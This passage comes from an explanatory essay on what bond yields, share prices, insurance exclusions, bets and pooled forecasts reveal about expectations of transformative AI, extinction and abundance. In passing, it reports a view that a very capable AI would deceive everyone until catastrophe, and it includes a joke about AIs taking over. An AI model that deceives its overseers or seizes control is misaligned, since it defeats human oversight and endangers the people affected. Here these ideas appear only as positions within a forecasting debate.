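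Investors may also have changed their minds about extinction. Lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation, since it would not by itself reduce the yields on inflation-linked bonds.

### Turning the fall into beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi used a version of the formula that links interest rates to growth and extinction to calculate how much beliefs would have had to change. Real rates for loans that begin ten years in the future fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release. If only the perceived yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or the end of scarcity) changed, it must have fallen by 0.098 points. If only expected growth changed, and people's aversion to uneven consumption is 2, expected annual growth must have fallen by half as much, 0.049 points.

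Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower rates, but uncertainty about a permanent growth rate compounds over time, so it should lower rates more on longer loans. Andrews and Farboodi found no sign of that pattern.

These amounts are small for one release but large when multiplied by 30. Expected annual growth would have fallen by 1.47 points, about three-quarters of a 2% growth rate. Alternatively, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points, so investors must have started with a chance at least that high. The 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, so subtracting 2.93 points for extreme outcomes would leave a negative amount for growth and impatience. Neither fall is believable at its full size, and Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible.

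Long-term real rates also rose over the period as a whole. Basil Halperin told the Mercatus Center that the 30-year rate was 2.75% at the end of March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years, and that he thinks monetary policy probably caused the rise since the pandemic. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* finds that since January 2023, a long-term real rate fell by a total of about one percentage point on 43 release days and rose by about two on all other days. PIMCO doesn't report how often 43 random days would have produced such a fall, and as an asset manager that specialises in bonds, it has a commercial interest in bonds being attractive.

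### Other reasons for yields to fall

Yields could also fall because investors expect AI to succeed. In Caleb Maresca's model of unequal gains, the effect on yields is "negative and muted" at every maturity, according to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, which matches the direction found in the event study. Maryam Farboodi gave MIT Sloan similar explanations involving job losses and inequality, but said she and Andrews had no specific evidence for them. Ricardo Caballero's model of extra saving by the wealthy also predicts lower yields.

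Government finances could have the same effect. Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig argue in their post *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that owning US government bonds is a bet on productivity, because tax revenue rises much more than spending when growth speeds up. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt, and that yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully took this into account.

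Kung and Paron report that the ten-year yield fell by an average of 0.09 percentage points over fifteen days across 17 AI releases in an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study. By their figures, a rise of about 0.01 points in expected growth would be enough to cause this fall. In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, a fall of about that size corresponds to a drop of 0.05 points in expected growth. Two reasonable models therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether investors became more or less optimistic.

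If the public-debt explanation were right, the price of insurance against a US default should also have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in it. PIMCO's results fit the explanation somewhat better. PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in yields to the term premium, the extra return that investors demand for tying up their money for a long time. Safer government debt would reduce that premium, but the premium would also fall if nervous workers were looking for somewhere safe to put their savings.

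The interpretation has also changed between versions of the study, although the direction of the result has not. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) concluded that, under a simple model, releases had led investors to expect less growth, less existential risk or both. When a version called *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* appeared that September, Tyler Cowen answered the question in its title with "No". The July 2026 version says that investors "may take seriously the possibility" of transformative effects.

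### The opposite result for open models

Nearly all the models in the early versions of the study were closed models, which customers can use only through the company that made them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, and run or modify it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeated the study with 24 closed models and 23 open ones released up to August 2025.

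Fifteen trading days after a closed model was released, the 30-year yield was 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower than 15 days before the release, relative to its trend. After an open model was released, it was 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points higher. The effect was close to zero when the two kinds of release were combined. The rises and falls would therefore roughly cancel over the years, and the total would no longer be implausibly large.

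The rise in yields after open releases is the less certain part of this result. In some of his checks, it is hard to distinguish from chance, although the difference between open and closed releases usually remains. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, which both make open models, to their own list, yields still fell around the "faster" releases, but the fall was less statistically significant.

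Björkegren's finding makes it harder to treat yields as a measure of how soon investors expect superintelligence, because Metaculus forecasts moved by similar amounts after releases of open and closed models, while yields moved in opposite directions. He also found no meaningful difference in how yields moved after releases that brought the Metaculus date forward and those that pushed it back, the most important comparison in Andrews and Farboodi's study. The two studies' results may be compatible, because he combined open and closed models for that comparison and their effects could have cancelled out. When he looked at closed models alone, yields fell further after releases that brought the date forward, but the estimate was too imprecise to settle the matter.

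Investors may think that open models spread the gains more widely, or that many more companies will borrow money to build on them. Either belief would raise rates, and so would fear that open models are dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, has called releasing such models openly "sheer catastrophe". Björkegren doesn't choose among these explanations, and adds that the release dates of open and closed models may have coincided with different market movements by chance.

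### What a forecaster can infer

The thirty releases provide less evidence than thirty separate experiments would, because the longer windows around them overlap. An average trading day falls within two of these windows, and the whole period has room for only about 13 without overlap. The study also isn't an independent test of the 2025 result, since most of the 2023 and 2024 dates appear in both. The 2025 releases are a better check, and yields also fell around the "faster" ones, but there are only nine.

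Suppose a forecaster initially thinks there is a 50% chance that investors in government bonds respond to AI news. She might give results like these a 45% chance if investors do respond and a 15% chance if they don't. The 15% is well above the p-value of 0.039 because the researchers could have chosen other dates, companies and windows, and because Björkegren's combined effect is close to zero. The likelihood ratio is 3, which raises her estimate to 75%.

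This should change how she interprets low interest rates, in two opposing ways. It now looks less likely that bond investors have never thought about superintelligence, which makes low rates stronger evidence that transformative AI is far off. But yields that fall after good news about AI also make it more believable that AI could enrich a few people and leave rates low, which weakens that evidence. She has no good way to tell which effect is larger, so her forecast of when transformative AI will arrive should stay about where it was.

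The falls in yields should not change her forecast of how superintelligence will turn out either. Yields would fall if investors became less afraid of extinction, less hopeful of abundance, more afraid of unemployment or more confident in the government's finances. To read the falls as reassurance about extinction, she would have to show that the other three contributed little, and the published data don't allow that.

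The models released in 2026 could provide a cleaner test if researchers fix the dates and windows before looking at the yields. They could also state in advance what each explanation predicts for other prices. For example, if good AI news makes US debt safer, insurance against a US default should become cheaper at the same time.

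## Share prices, insurance and bets

Tyler Cowen thinks that people who expect an AI catastrophe should back that belief with trades in the stock market. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he describes asking them whether they are short the market, meaning that they hold trades that make money when prices fall. Many answer that nobody can short the apocalypse. Cowen replies that prices should begin to fall as signs of trouble appear, so a worried investor could collect her winnings before the catastrophe. He suggests that she could then send the money to Somalia to relieve suffering in the years that remain.

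### Cowen's challenge

At a conference in Berkeley, several worried people told Cowen that there would be no such signs, because a very capable AI would deceive everyone until the end. The blogger Rohit Krishnan argues in Strange Loop Canon's *betting on ai risk* that anyone who gives this answer must believe both that she is right about the danger and that she can't persuade other investors in time. If she could persuade them, prices would fall and she would profit.

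Cowen returned to the subject in August 2026, in reply to the journalist Tom Chivers. Chivers had explained that he expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which makes shorting a terrible idea, and that shorting would be pointless in the less likely case where AI kills everyone. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen answers that Chivers can keep his shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on far out-of-the-money puts. A put is the right to sell something at a fixed price until a set date. When that price is far below the current market price, the put is cheap and pays only in a crash.

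Suppose a share index stands at 100, and a put that lets its owner sell at 70 during the next year costs £1. In most years the owner loses the £1. If the index falls to 30, the owner can buy at 30 and sell at 70, bringing in £40. People who buy such puts year after year accept many small losses in exchange for an occasional very large gain. Econlib (2015) explains that they don't claim to know when a crash will come.

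Puts also help if shares soar before they crash. An investor who shorts the index at 100 loses twice her original stake if it climbs to 300, and may be bankrupt before the crash. The owner of a put can lose only what she paid for it, and each year she can buy a new one at a higher selling price.

Whether the puts are worth buying depends on her forecast. If ordinary causes bring a crash this deep in 1.5% of years, the put pays 60p on average. The seller charges £1 because he wants compensation for the risk of a huge loss. Suppose she also sees a 1% yearly risk of an AI catastrophe, about 10% over a decade, and thinks half of such catastrophes would follow a crash she could profit from. Her chance of a payout rises to 2% and the average payout to 80p, still less than the price. With a 5% yearly risk, or 40% over a decade, the average payout is £1.60.

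Cowen's challenge is therefore a good one for somebody who gives catastrophe a 40% chance within ten years and expects a visible slide towards it. It is much weaker against Evan Hubinger's forecast of 10%. Someone with that forecast might still buy the puts as insurance, just as people insure their houses even though they lose money on average, but only if they could use the money between the market crash and the catastrophe.

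Cowen suspects that people worried about AI don't buy puts because, deep down, they sense that it "really won't be that bad after all". He may be right about some of them. But not buying puts is evidence only of how sincerely someone holds a belief, so it is almost no help in forecasting superintelligence.

### Why worried people own AI shares

The commentator Matthew Yglesias (2026) took up Cowen's question in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*. He reported that people who worry about AI safety mostly give him optimistic investment advice. They told him to buy Nvidia. Some recommend far out-of-the-money calls on index funds, which pay off if the market rises sharply and are the reverse of Cowen's puts. Yglesias explains that these people believe AI will transform the economy and that it might then kill everyone. The first belief matters far more to an investor. He argues that,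 in market terms, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble.

Cowen and Krishnan reply that owning Nvidia is a bet that AI will be powerful, not that it will be deadly. Cowen adds that buying shares is an easy bet, because an investor can be completely wrong about AI and still earn an ordinary return. That is a fair criticism of anyone who cites their own Nvidia profits as proof that they were right about extinction. Yglesias himself finds it a little embarrassing that the worried view is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

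But it doesn't follow that she should sell. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reproduces a 2024 post from the blog Model Thinking, which uses a standard model of how to divide savings between bonds, AI shares and other shares. In this model, a higher chance of extinction does not change the best mix, because extinction would make bonds as worthless as shares. It can be a reason to save less and spend more, though the effect is small for people who are very averse to risk. The model assumes that the average return on shares and their riskiness stay the same over time. Cowen expects a crash before the catastrophe, which would break that assumption, so the result applies to his argument only if the catastrophe is sudden.

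The autumn of 2026 offered a small test of whether fear of AI lowers share prices. Warnings of extinction were on the evening news in September, yet the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, didn't peak until 6 October. In *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?*, the economist Laurence Kotlikoff (2026) reports that it had fallen 8% by 1 November, and he expects a much larger fall. The drop so far is far too small for the put in the example to pay out. It is also hard to interpret, because people may have sold out of fear of AI or because they doubted that it would make money.

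### How extinction and growth cancel out in a share price

A simple formula shows why share prices are so hard to read. If a company's cash flow grows at a steady rate for ever, its value is:

value = next year's cash flow / (discount rate − growth rate)

The discount rate is the yearly return that investors require. If they require 7% and a company's cash flow grows by 3% a year, the gap is 4 percentage points and the shares are worth 25 times yearly cash flow. As with interest rates, a 1% yearly risk of extinction adds one point to the required return, which widens the gap to 5 points and lowers the value of the shares to 20 times cash flow.

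A 10% chance of human extinction within a decade thus lowers the price by a fifth. A permanent extra percentage point of annual growth would restore it, as would about three extra points a year for ten years. Investors revise their growth forecasts by that much for ordinary reasons, so nobody could tell from a multiple of 25 whether a company is safe or is growing faster in a more dangerous world.

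Liron Shapira has answered Cowen with a calculation of this kind. He says that a "doomer DCF", a discounted cash flow valuation using a doomer's assumptions, values the S&P 500 at 20 times forecast earnings, which is where it trades. His calculation shows that a high p(doom) is compatible with today's share prices, but so is a p(doom) of zero with slightly slower growth. He concedes more to Cowen on interest rates.

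The formula also hides a complication about who benefits. If AI makes everyone richer, investors require a higher return, for the same reason that interest rates should rise. In the example, suppose that investors' own consumption grows one point faster along with the company's profits. If their aversion to uneven consumption is 2, the return they require rises by two points:

| Case | Gap | Value as a multiple of cash flow |
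|---|---|---|
| No AI effect | 4% | 25 |
| 1% yearly extinction risk | 5% | 20 |
| Same risk, profits grow one point faster | 4% | 25 |
| Same risk, profits and investors' consumption both grow one point faster | 6% | 17 |

Widely shared abundance could make shares cheaper relative to profits, while a boom that benefits only a few companies makes those companies' shares more expensive.

Comparing the share prices of different companies can isolate narrower fears. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* reports that worry about AI-assisted hacking has helped to push the share price of CrowdStrike, a cyber-security company, to nearly 200 times its forecast earnings, more than double its price six months earlier. The article suggests that the companies most exposed to hacking and fraud should meanwhile be falling in price. A worried investor could buy credit-default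 swaps on regional banks' debt, which pay out if the banks default. If security companies rose while their most vulnerable customers fell, that would be decent evidence that investors expect more hacking, but not that they expect extinction.

### "Hedging the Singularity"

High prices for AI shares could even reflect fear. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, presents a model in which investors buy AI shares as insurance against losing their livelihoods to AI.

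In Chen's model, each year brings a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce. In his main example, total consumption rises by 50% but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. Chen assumes the household is strongly averse to such losses, so an extra pound becomes about 3.2 times as valuable to it as before. The dividends of AI companies rise to 3.2 times their previous level, while those of other companies rise by only a fifth. Because AI shares pay most when the household most needs the money, it will pay a high price for them in advance.

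The household wants to insure itself fully but can't, because much of the wealth would go to founders, early investors and companies that don't exist yet, and ordinary investors can't buy a claim on that wealth. If everyone could, listed AI shares would lose most of their extra value.

Chen's results give the price of each kind of share as a multiple of its yearly dividend:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
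|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

Extinction risk reduces the premium because households can't use an insurance payout if they are dead. The second and last rows have nearly the same prices, although one has no extinction risk and the other has a one-in-five chance that a singularity kills everyone. Even an observer who knew that the model was correct couldn't work out from both prices how much extinction risk investors perceived.

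The paper is also an experiment in automated research. Chen wrote the preface, and AI agents wrote the rest from his outline. He says there that the agents missed relevant studies and made minor mathematical errors. He also says that a later result, about when households would want to block AI development, is incorrect as stated because his instructions were flawed. That result doesn't affect the share prices above.

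The larger weakness is the lack of data. The model shows that fear can raise the price of AI shares, but the paper doesn't show that it has. The paper points out that the Nasdaq has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but acknowledges that part of this reflects higher earnings and that both indexes contain many AI companies. Investors who expect AI companies to make a lot of money would also pay high prices for their shares.

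### Insurers' exclusions

A premium for AI damage would probably be a more direct measure of fear than a share price, but insurers have mostly tried to avoid selling the cover. Hindustan Times reports that in 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, released a template that excludes damage caused by generative AI from a wide range of claims. Several large insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude such damage. A few start-ups hope to sell this cover, but they are tiny compared with the need.

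Insurers may exclude AI damage simply because they can't tell how large the risk is, rather than because they have judged it to be very high. Take a policy that pays £10 million if a customer's AI system causes a serious accident. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, a fair premium is £10,000, and if it is 2%, a fair premium is £200,000. An insurer that charges something in between will lose the careful customers, who know it is too much for them, and keep the reckless ones. The same AI model may also be running at thousands of companies, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Either problem is a good reason to exclude AI damage, even if the average risk turns out to be low.

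The exclusions concern events like faulty advice, fraud and data breaches. Insurers have no financial reason to exclude extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. An insurer certain of extinction in 2035 could still sell cover against it and keep the premiums until then. A forecaster can reasonably take the exclusions as a sign that serious AI accidents are possible and hard to predict. But the exclusions are almost no evidence about whether superintelligence would kill everyone, because their likelihood ratio on that question is close to one.

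In the most extreme cases, policyholders would also have no human insurer able to pay their claims. If AIs took over and kept people alive, only the AIs could pay, and the Hindustan Times article jokes that they would probably check the policy for reasons not to.

### A bet on explosive growth

Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* gives the terms of a bet that five people made in August 2026. One side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count.

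The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against them, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000. The totals are $60,000 and $240,000, so the odds are 4 to 1. If money is worth the same whoever wins, the fast-growth side breaks even on average when the chance of fast growth is 20%, because 20% × $240,000 equals 80% × $60,000.

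Money probably won't be worth the same, though. If a boom makes the bettors rich, an extra dollar will matter less to them. Suppose it is worth half as much:

*p* × $240,000 × ½ = (1 − *p*) × $60,000

The solution is *p* = 1/3, so the break-even belief is 33%. The adjustment also applies to Moll and Ho, on the other side of the bet. They would pay any losses in money that is worth less to them, so they can accept the bet if their belief is below 33%, whereas a simple reading of the odds suggests it must be below 20%.

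A discount of half is large for this bet. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, as economists often assume, it halves only when income doubles, which takes five years of 15% growth. After one year of that growth, the dollar has lost only 13% of its value, and the break-even belief is 22%. The right discount for each bettor depends on how long they expect a boom to last and how much they would share in it.

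Even an exact break-even figure would give only a limit on each person's belief. MacAskill might think fast growth has a 25% chance or a 70% chance, and Moll might think it has a 15% chance or none. Five people negotiated the odds on social media, with no other traders to move them. Alex Tabarrok, Cowen's co-author on the blog, who once called a bet "a tax on bullshit", thinks both sides are sincere and would side with Moll.

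The bet is useful for forecasting abundance, because it has a clear measure and a deadline, but not for forecasting disaster. Someone who expects explosive growth and then disaster belongs on MacAskill's side with the optimists, and someone who expects a sudden disaster with no boom first has no reason to join either side. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer, who doubts that AI will change much, proposed a three-year bet with a similar limit in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*. It would test whether AI has large effects soon, so people who fear those effects would be on the same side as people who want them.

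### Why nobody can run a market on extinction

A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract pays £1 when a candidate wins an election and trades at 30p, the price implies that she has roughly a 30% chance of winning. People who think her chance is higher will buy, which raises the price.

A contract that pays £1 if humanity goes extinct by 2036 should have a price close to zero, even if traders are certain of extinction, because it pays nothing if people survive and nobody can collect if they don't. The opposite contract, which pays £1 if humanity survives, should cost the same as a safe bond, because both pay in every future in which anyone can spend money. Neither price measures how likely traders think extinction is. Forecasting sites that award points instead of money avoid this pricing problem, but the points give people no more reason to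 be right about extinction.

Traders can bet instead on events that are linked to extinction but that they would survive to collect on. The obvious choice is a smaller disaster, such as an AI-driven event that kills fifty people or does $100 billion of damage. Markets on such disasters would be valuable in themselves, but they are a seriously flawed guide to extinction, because people who worry more about these disasters can worry less about far larger ones. This is true of the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, compared with its experts. If each group traded on its beliefs, the superforecasters would pay more for the disaster contract.

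People can also bet on policy events. Suppose a contract pays £1 if the United States and China sign a treaty to pause AI development. A woman gives the treaty a 20% chance, and thinks humanity has a 95% chance of surviving with it and a 70% chance without it. Money is useful to her only if she survives, which she gives a 75% chance (20% × 95% plus 80% × 70%). The chance that the treaty is signed and she survives is 19%, or about a quarter of that 75%. She should therefore pay up to 25p for the contract, 5p more than her 20% estimate alone would imply.

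Those five pence come from her fear of extinction, so the price does in principle reflect that fear, but an observer sees only the total. A price of 25p could come from frightened traders who give the treaty a 20% chance or calm ones who give it 25%, and most people who trade on treaties are thinking about diplomacy. The calculation also assumes that money is equally valuable to her in every future she survives. If the treaty gave researchers time to make superintelligence safe and everyone became rich, her winnings would be worth much less to her.

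People who are worried about an AI catastrophe and have a few million dollars could ask a bank for a custom financial product. In Strange Loop Canon, Krishnan imagines an "AI Collapse Linked Note" and a swap in which the buyer pays regular premiums and receives a payout when a defined catastrophe occurs. The buyer wouldn't have to guess the year, but would still have to define the catastrophe in advance and find a counterparty who could pay after it. Krishnan concludes that a person who can't say what will happen or when has very little to bet on.

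The remaining substitute reverses the order of the payments. An optimist gives a worried woman £1,000 today, and she pays back £2,000 in ten years if they are both still alive. At 5% interest, £1,000 would grow to £1,629 in that time, so the terms are bad for her if she is sure to survive. She expects to gain only if she puts the chance of extinction above about 19%.

Such bets stay small because she benefits only if she spends the money before the end comes, and the optimist has to trust that someone who isn't saving for the future will have £2,000 in ten years. If a bank will lend to her at 5%, she would do better to borrow there, because she would owe £1,629 instead of £2,000. Accepting the bet wouldn't prove that she fears extinction, either. A woman who was certain she would survive would find the same terms just as attractive if she thought she had a 21% chance of being ten times richer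 by then, since repaying £2,000 would matter little to her if she were that rich.

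## Combining the signals into one estimate

A forecaster who has looked at benchmarks, incidents, surveys, bond yields and bets has about ten signals to combine. Some bear on only part of her question, and several stem from the same few events, so she can't simply multiply their likelihood ratios.

### Four tests of a signal's weight

Laypeople have a similar problem when they can't follow the reasoning of two experts who disagree. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five things they can still look at: how well each expert argues, how many others agree, what third parties think of the two, what each stands to gain, and how often each has been right before. Four tests based largely on his list work for prices and benchmarks as well as for people.

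A forecaster should look for signals with a likelihood ratio far from one, meaning signals that are much more likely, or much less likely, if the outcome she is forecasting is true than if it is false. Growth in the length of tasks AI can complete is such a signal for when superintelligence will arrive, but not for how it would turn out.

A signal's source should have a record on similar questions. Goldman's example is a solar eclipse predicted for Santa Fe in 2130. Few people can check the calculation today, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether it was right. After enough successes, people can trust astronomers without understanding the mathematics. Forecasters of AI progress have begun to build such a record, but nobody can build one on human extinction.

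A signal should add information that the others lack. People forget this test most often, because five sources that agree seem like five separate reasons even when they rely on the same information.

Finally, she should ask whether the source gains from the answer. Goldman cites research finding that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen more promising drugs to study, which would explain some of the gap. Still, she should discount good news from a company and take bad news from it very seriously, such as an AI developer's report of a fault in its own model.

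The ratings below are rough judgements that take all four tests into account.

| Signal | Arrival date | Loss of control | Extinction | Abundance | Main reason to discount it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trends | Strong | Weak | Very weak | Weak | Mostly tasks that a computer can mark |
| Alignment tests and incidents | Very weak | Moderate | Weak | Very weak | A superintelligence may behave differently |
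| Arguments about power-seeking | None | Moderate | Weak | None | Nobody can test the last steps |
| AI experts' forecasts | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Weak | Experts read each other, and some have careers at stake |
| Superforecasters' forecasts | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Their record is on short-range questions |
| Level of long-term interest rates | Weak | None | Weak | Weak | Many other things move rates |
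| Bond yields around model releases | Very weak | None | Very weak | Very weak | Several opposite explanations fit |
| AI share prices | Weak | None | None | Weak | Fear and hope can both raise them |
| Insurers' exclusions | None | Very weak | None | None | They concern ordinary accidents |
| Bets on explosive growth | Weak | None | None | Weak | Five people set the odds |

The only strong rating is for capability trends as evidence of the arrival date. No signal in the extinction column is rated above weak, so a forecast of extinction will stay close to the forecaster's initial estimate.

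### Counting the same fact twice

Suppose a forecaster starts at 10% and finds three signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the signals are independent, her odds rise from 1:9 to 8:9, or a probability of 47%. If all three reflect the same fact, she should count it only once, and her odds rise to 2:9, or 18%.

Most real cases fall in between. The general rule for two signals is:

combined ratio = ratio of signal A × ratio of signal B for someone who already knows A

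If B only repeats A, the second ratio is one. If the second and third signals each add a little information, with ratios of 1.2, the combined ratio is 2.9 and her final estimate is 24%.

Goldman proves that in the extreme case, where followers believe whatever their guru believes, a listener who has heard the guru learns nothing from the followers, however many there are. The same is true of a follower who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, if she agrees equally often when he is right and when he is wrong. Her agreement adds something only if she is more likely to agree when he is right, perhaps because she has checked his reasons or run her own experiment.

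Dates help a forecaster find the overlap between signals. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered before July's break-in at Hugging Face, so she can add the break-in as new evidence. If the panel answers again, its new figures will already reflect the break-in, and she should stop adding it separately.

One event can affect several signals. GPT-4's release in March 2023 shows up in Epoch AI's capabilities index and in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate that spring, in which three worried specialists lowered their forecasts because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI. Metaculus forecasters and investors could read the same news, although a bank failure in March obscures any effect on bond yields.

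Björkegren offers a longer series on the links from benchmarks to crowds and prices. He compared the scores of the models in his 47 releases on Arena, a public ranking, with movements in Metaculus's date for general AI and in bond yields. Yields didn't respond meaningfully differently to models that scored higher or came closer to the best model of the day. Share prices of American technology companies tied to AI may have fallen after open releases relative to closed ones, but he considers the data too noisy to be confident. So prices can depend on the same release as benchmark scores and still add mostly noise, rather than simply reflecting what the benchmarks measure.

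Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving by 2036 and thinks an impressive model release warrants a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises her estimate to 39%. If she applies the same ratio again to an expert's revised forecast, a move on Metaculus and a rise in share prices, she reaches 68% from evidence about a single model. An engineer who has used the model at work for a month may know something that the benchmark missed, so his opinion warrants a separate ratio. The opinion of an expert who has only read about the score adds almost no evidence.

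### Pooling other people's forecasts

Forecasts are harder to combine than raw evidence because each one already includes the forecaster's starting estimate. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes two experts who both start at 1/2, each receive a piece of evidence, and both end at 2/3. If they saw the same evidence, the correct combined estimate is 2/3. If their evidence was completely separate, each piece doubles the odds, so the combined odds are 4:1 and the correct estimate is 4/5.

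*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) describes an intermediate case. A coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and two experts each see a different flip. Both see heads, so each estimates a 2/3 chance that the next flip will be heads, but the two flips together justify 3/4. The average of their estimates is therefore too cautious, and moving it further from the starting estimate of 1/2, which researchers call extremizing, makes it more accurate.

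How far to extremize the average forecast, or move it closer to 0 or 1, depends on how much information the forecasters share. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that the best rule for combining forecasts changes smoothly from averaging to something more like voting as their information overlaps less. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) finds that extremizing generally improves the average forecast, but teams of superforecasters often need little or none because their forecasts have already converged.

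Suppose four forecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.4%, 3%, 10% and 25%. These figures are illustrative, but they cover roughly the range of medians in the surveys. To find the geometric mean of odds, we convert each forecast to odds, multiply the four together, take the fourth root and convert back to a probability. The table also shows what happens if the lowest forecaster becomes far more confident, or if a fifth person joins.

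| Rule | The four forecasts | Lowest falls to 0.004% | Fifth person says 25% | Fifth person says 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.6% | 9.5% | 12.7% | 7.8% |
| Median | 6.5% | 6.5% | 10% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.4% | 1.4% | 6.4% | 2.8% |

Inviting one more person can move the median from 6.5% to 3% or 10%, a larger change than switching from the median to either of the other rules. Goldman gives a related reason not to judge a view by how many people hold it. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, he says, a layperson who knew how each group forms its beliefs would have no reason to side with the creationists.

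*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, with exceptions. This mean gives very low forecasts a lot of weight, which is appropriate only if a forecaster who says 0.004% has strong evidence for it, rather than a habit of giving low numbers. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean of probabilities, because one unreliable source among many can't move it very far.

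The discussion under that post has a good counterexample. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth person puts it at one in ten. Their mean estimate is 1%, which would make the ticket a bargain.

The geometric mean of odds also has a flaw, since the pooled probabilities may not add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different one 50% and the others 25%. Pooling gives each event 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%. A forecaster who separately pools forecasts for extinction, abundance and everything else therefore has to rescale the results.

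One participant in the discussion reports that the geometric mean and the median of forecasts are both consistently more accurate than the ordinary mean on yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. But researchers can test these methods only on questions whose outcomes are known, and nobody has tested one on extinction.

Extremizing also requires knowing what probability the forecasters started from. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts with independent evidence both say 25%. The combined answer is 10% if they started at 50%, but 50% if they started at 10%. Similarly, the pooled 4.4% reflects a likelihood ratio of about 1/22 if the forecasters started at 50%, but 4.6 if they started at 1%. Raising that ratio to the power of 1.5, a fairly mild form of extremizing, gives a forecast of 1% in the first case and 9% in the second.

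People who forecast extinction start from different estimates and read many of the same papers and surveys, which is a good reason not to extremize their combined forecast at all. Reporting both means, 4.4% and 9.6%, is more honest than choosing one. The estimates being averaged also have to refer to the same outcome and deadline, or the average won't be a forecast of any particular event.

### Deferring to others or trusting one's own analysis

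A forecaster's own analysis may disagree with the pooled figure. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that she should almost always give way. Lewis thinks people should almost ignore the view they find most persuasive and adopt an idealised consensus of experts instead.

Philosophers mostly study a simpler case, a disagreement between peers, who are equally likely to be right. In David Christensen's standard example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 per person while the other gets $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, and neither is drunk or tired, each should become about as confident in the friend's answer as in her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) calls this the equal weight view. It compares the friends to two equally good thermometers that show 72 and 75 degrees, where holding one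 of them is no reason to believe it over the other.

Under the equal weight view, you also can't dismiss a peer just because she disagrees. A worried specialist therefore can't ignore the superforecasters on the grounds that their 0.4% estimate is absurd. He needs an independent reason, such as their ignorance or lack of effort. He can't cite lack of effort against the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, since the median sceptic spent more than twice as many hours on it as the median concerned participant.

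Two people who agree to split the difference between their forecasts still have to choose how to average them. The average of 25% and 0.4% is 12.7% using the ordinary mean and 3.5% using the geometric mean of odds.

The case for trusting one's own analysis starts from the risk of counting evidence twice. In 2005 the philosopher Thomas Kelly argued that a peer's belief is a product of the evidence, so a person who has already weighed that evidence double-counts it by adding the peer's belief. Critics answer that a competent reading of the evidence is itself informative. For example, when a forensic expert concludes that the traces point to the defendant, the jury learns more than it did from the traces alone.

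Kelly later gives an example that is harder to answer. Two people have evidence that justifies 30% confidence in a claim, and both misread it. One arrives at 70% and the other at 90%, so they compromise on 80%. Neither has corrected the other's mistake, and agreeing has probably reassured them. Forecasters of extinction could easily do the same if they all began with the same few published estimates.

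Jennifer Lackey defends a position in between. She argues that the more secure your belief was beforehand, the less a colleague's disagreement should move you. If a colleague denies that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, you should doubt the colleague. Her view is sensible, but nobody's case about superintelligence is nearly as secure as arithmetic.

Philosophers haven't reached a consensus on disagreement between peers that forecasters could defer to, either. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin, 2025) defends compromise between peers, after an "obituary" for the view had appeared. Critics point out that, by their own principle, people who hold this view should compromise with those who reject it.

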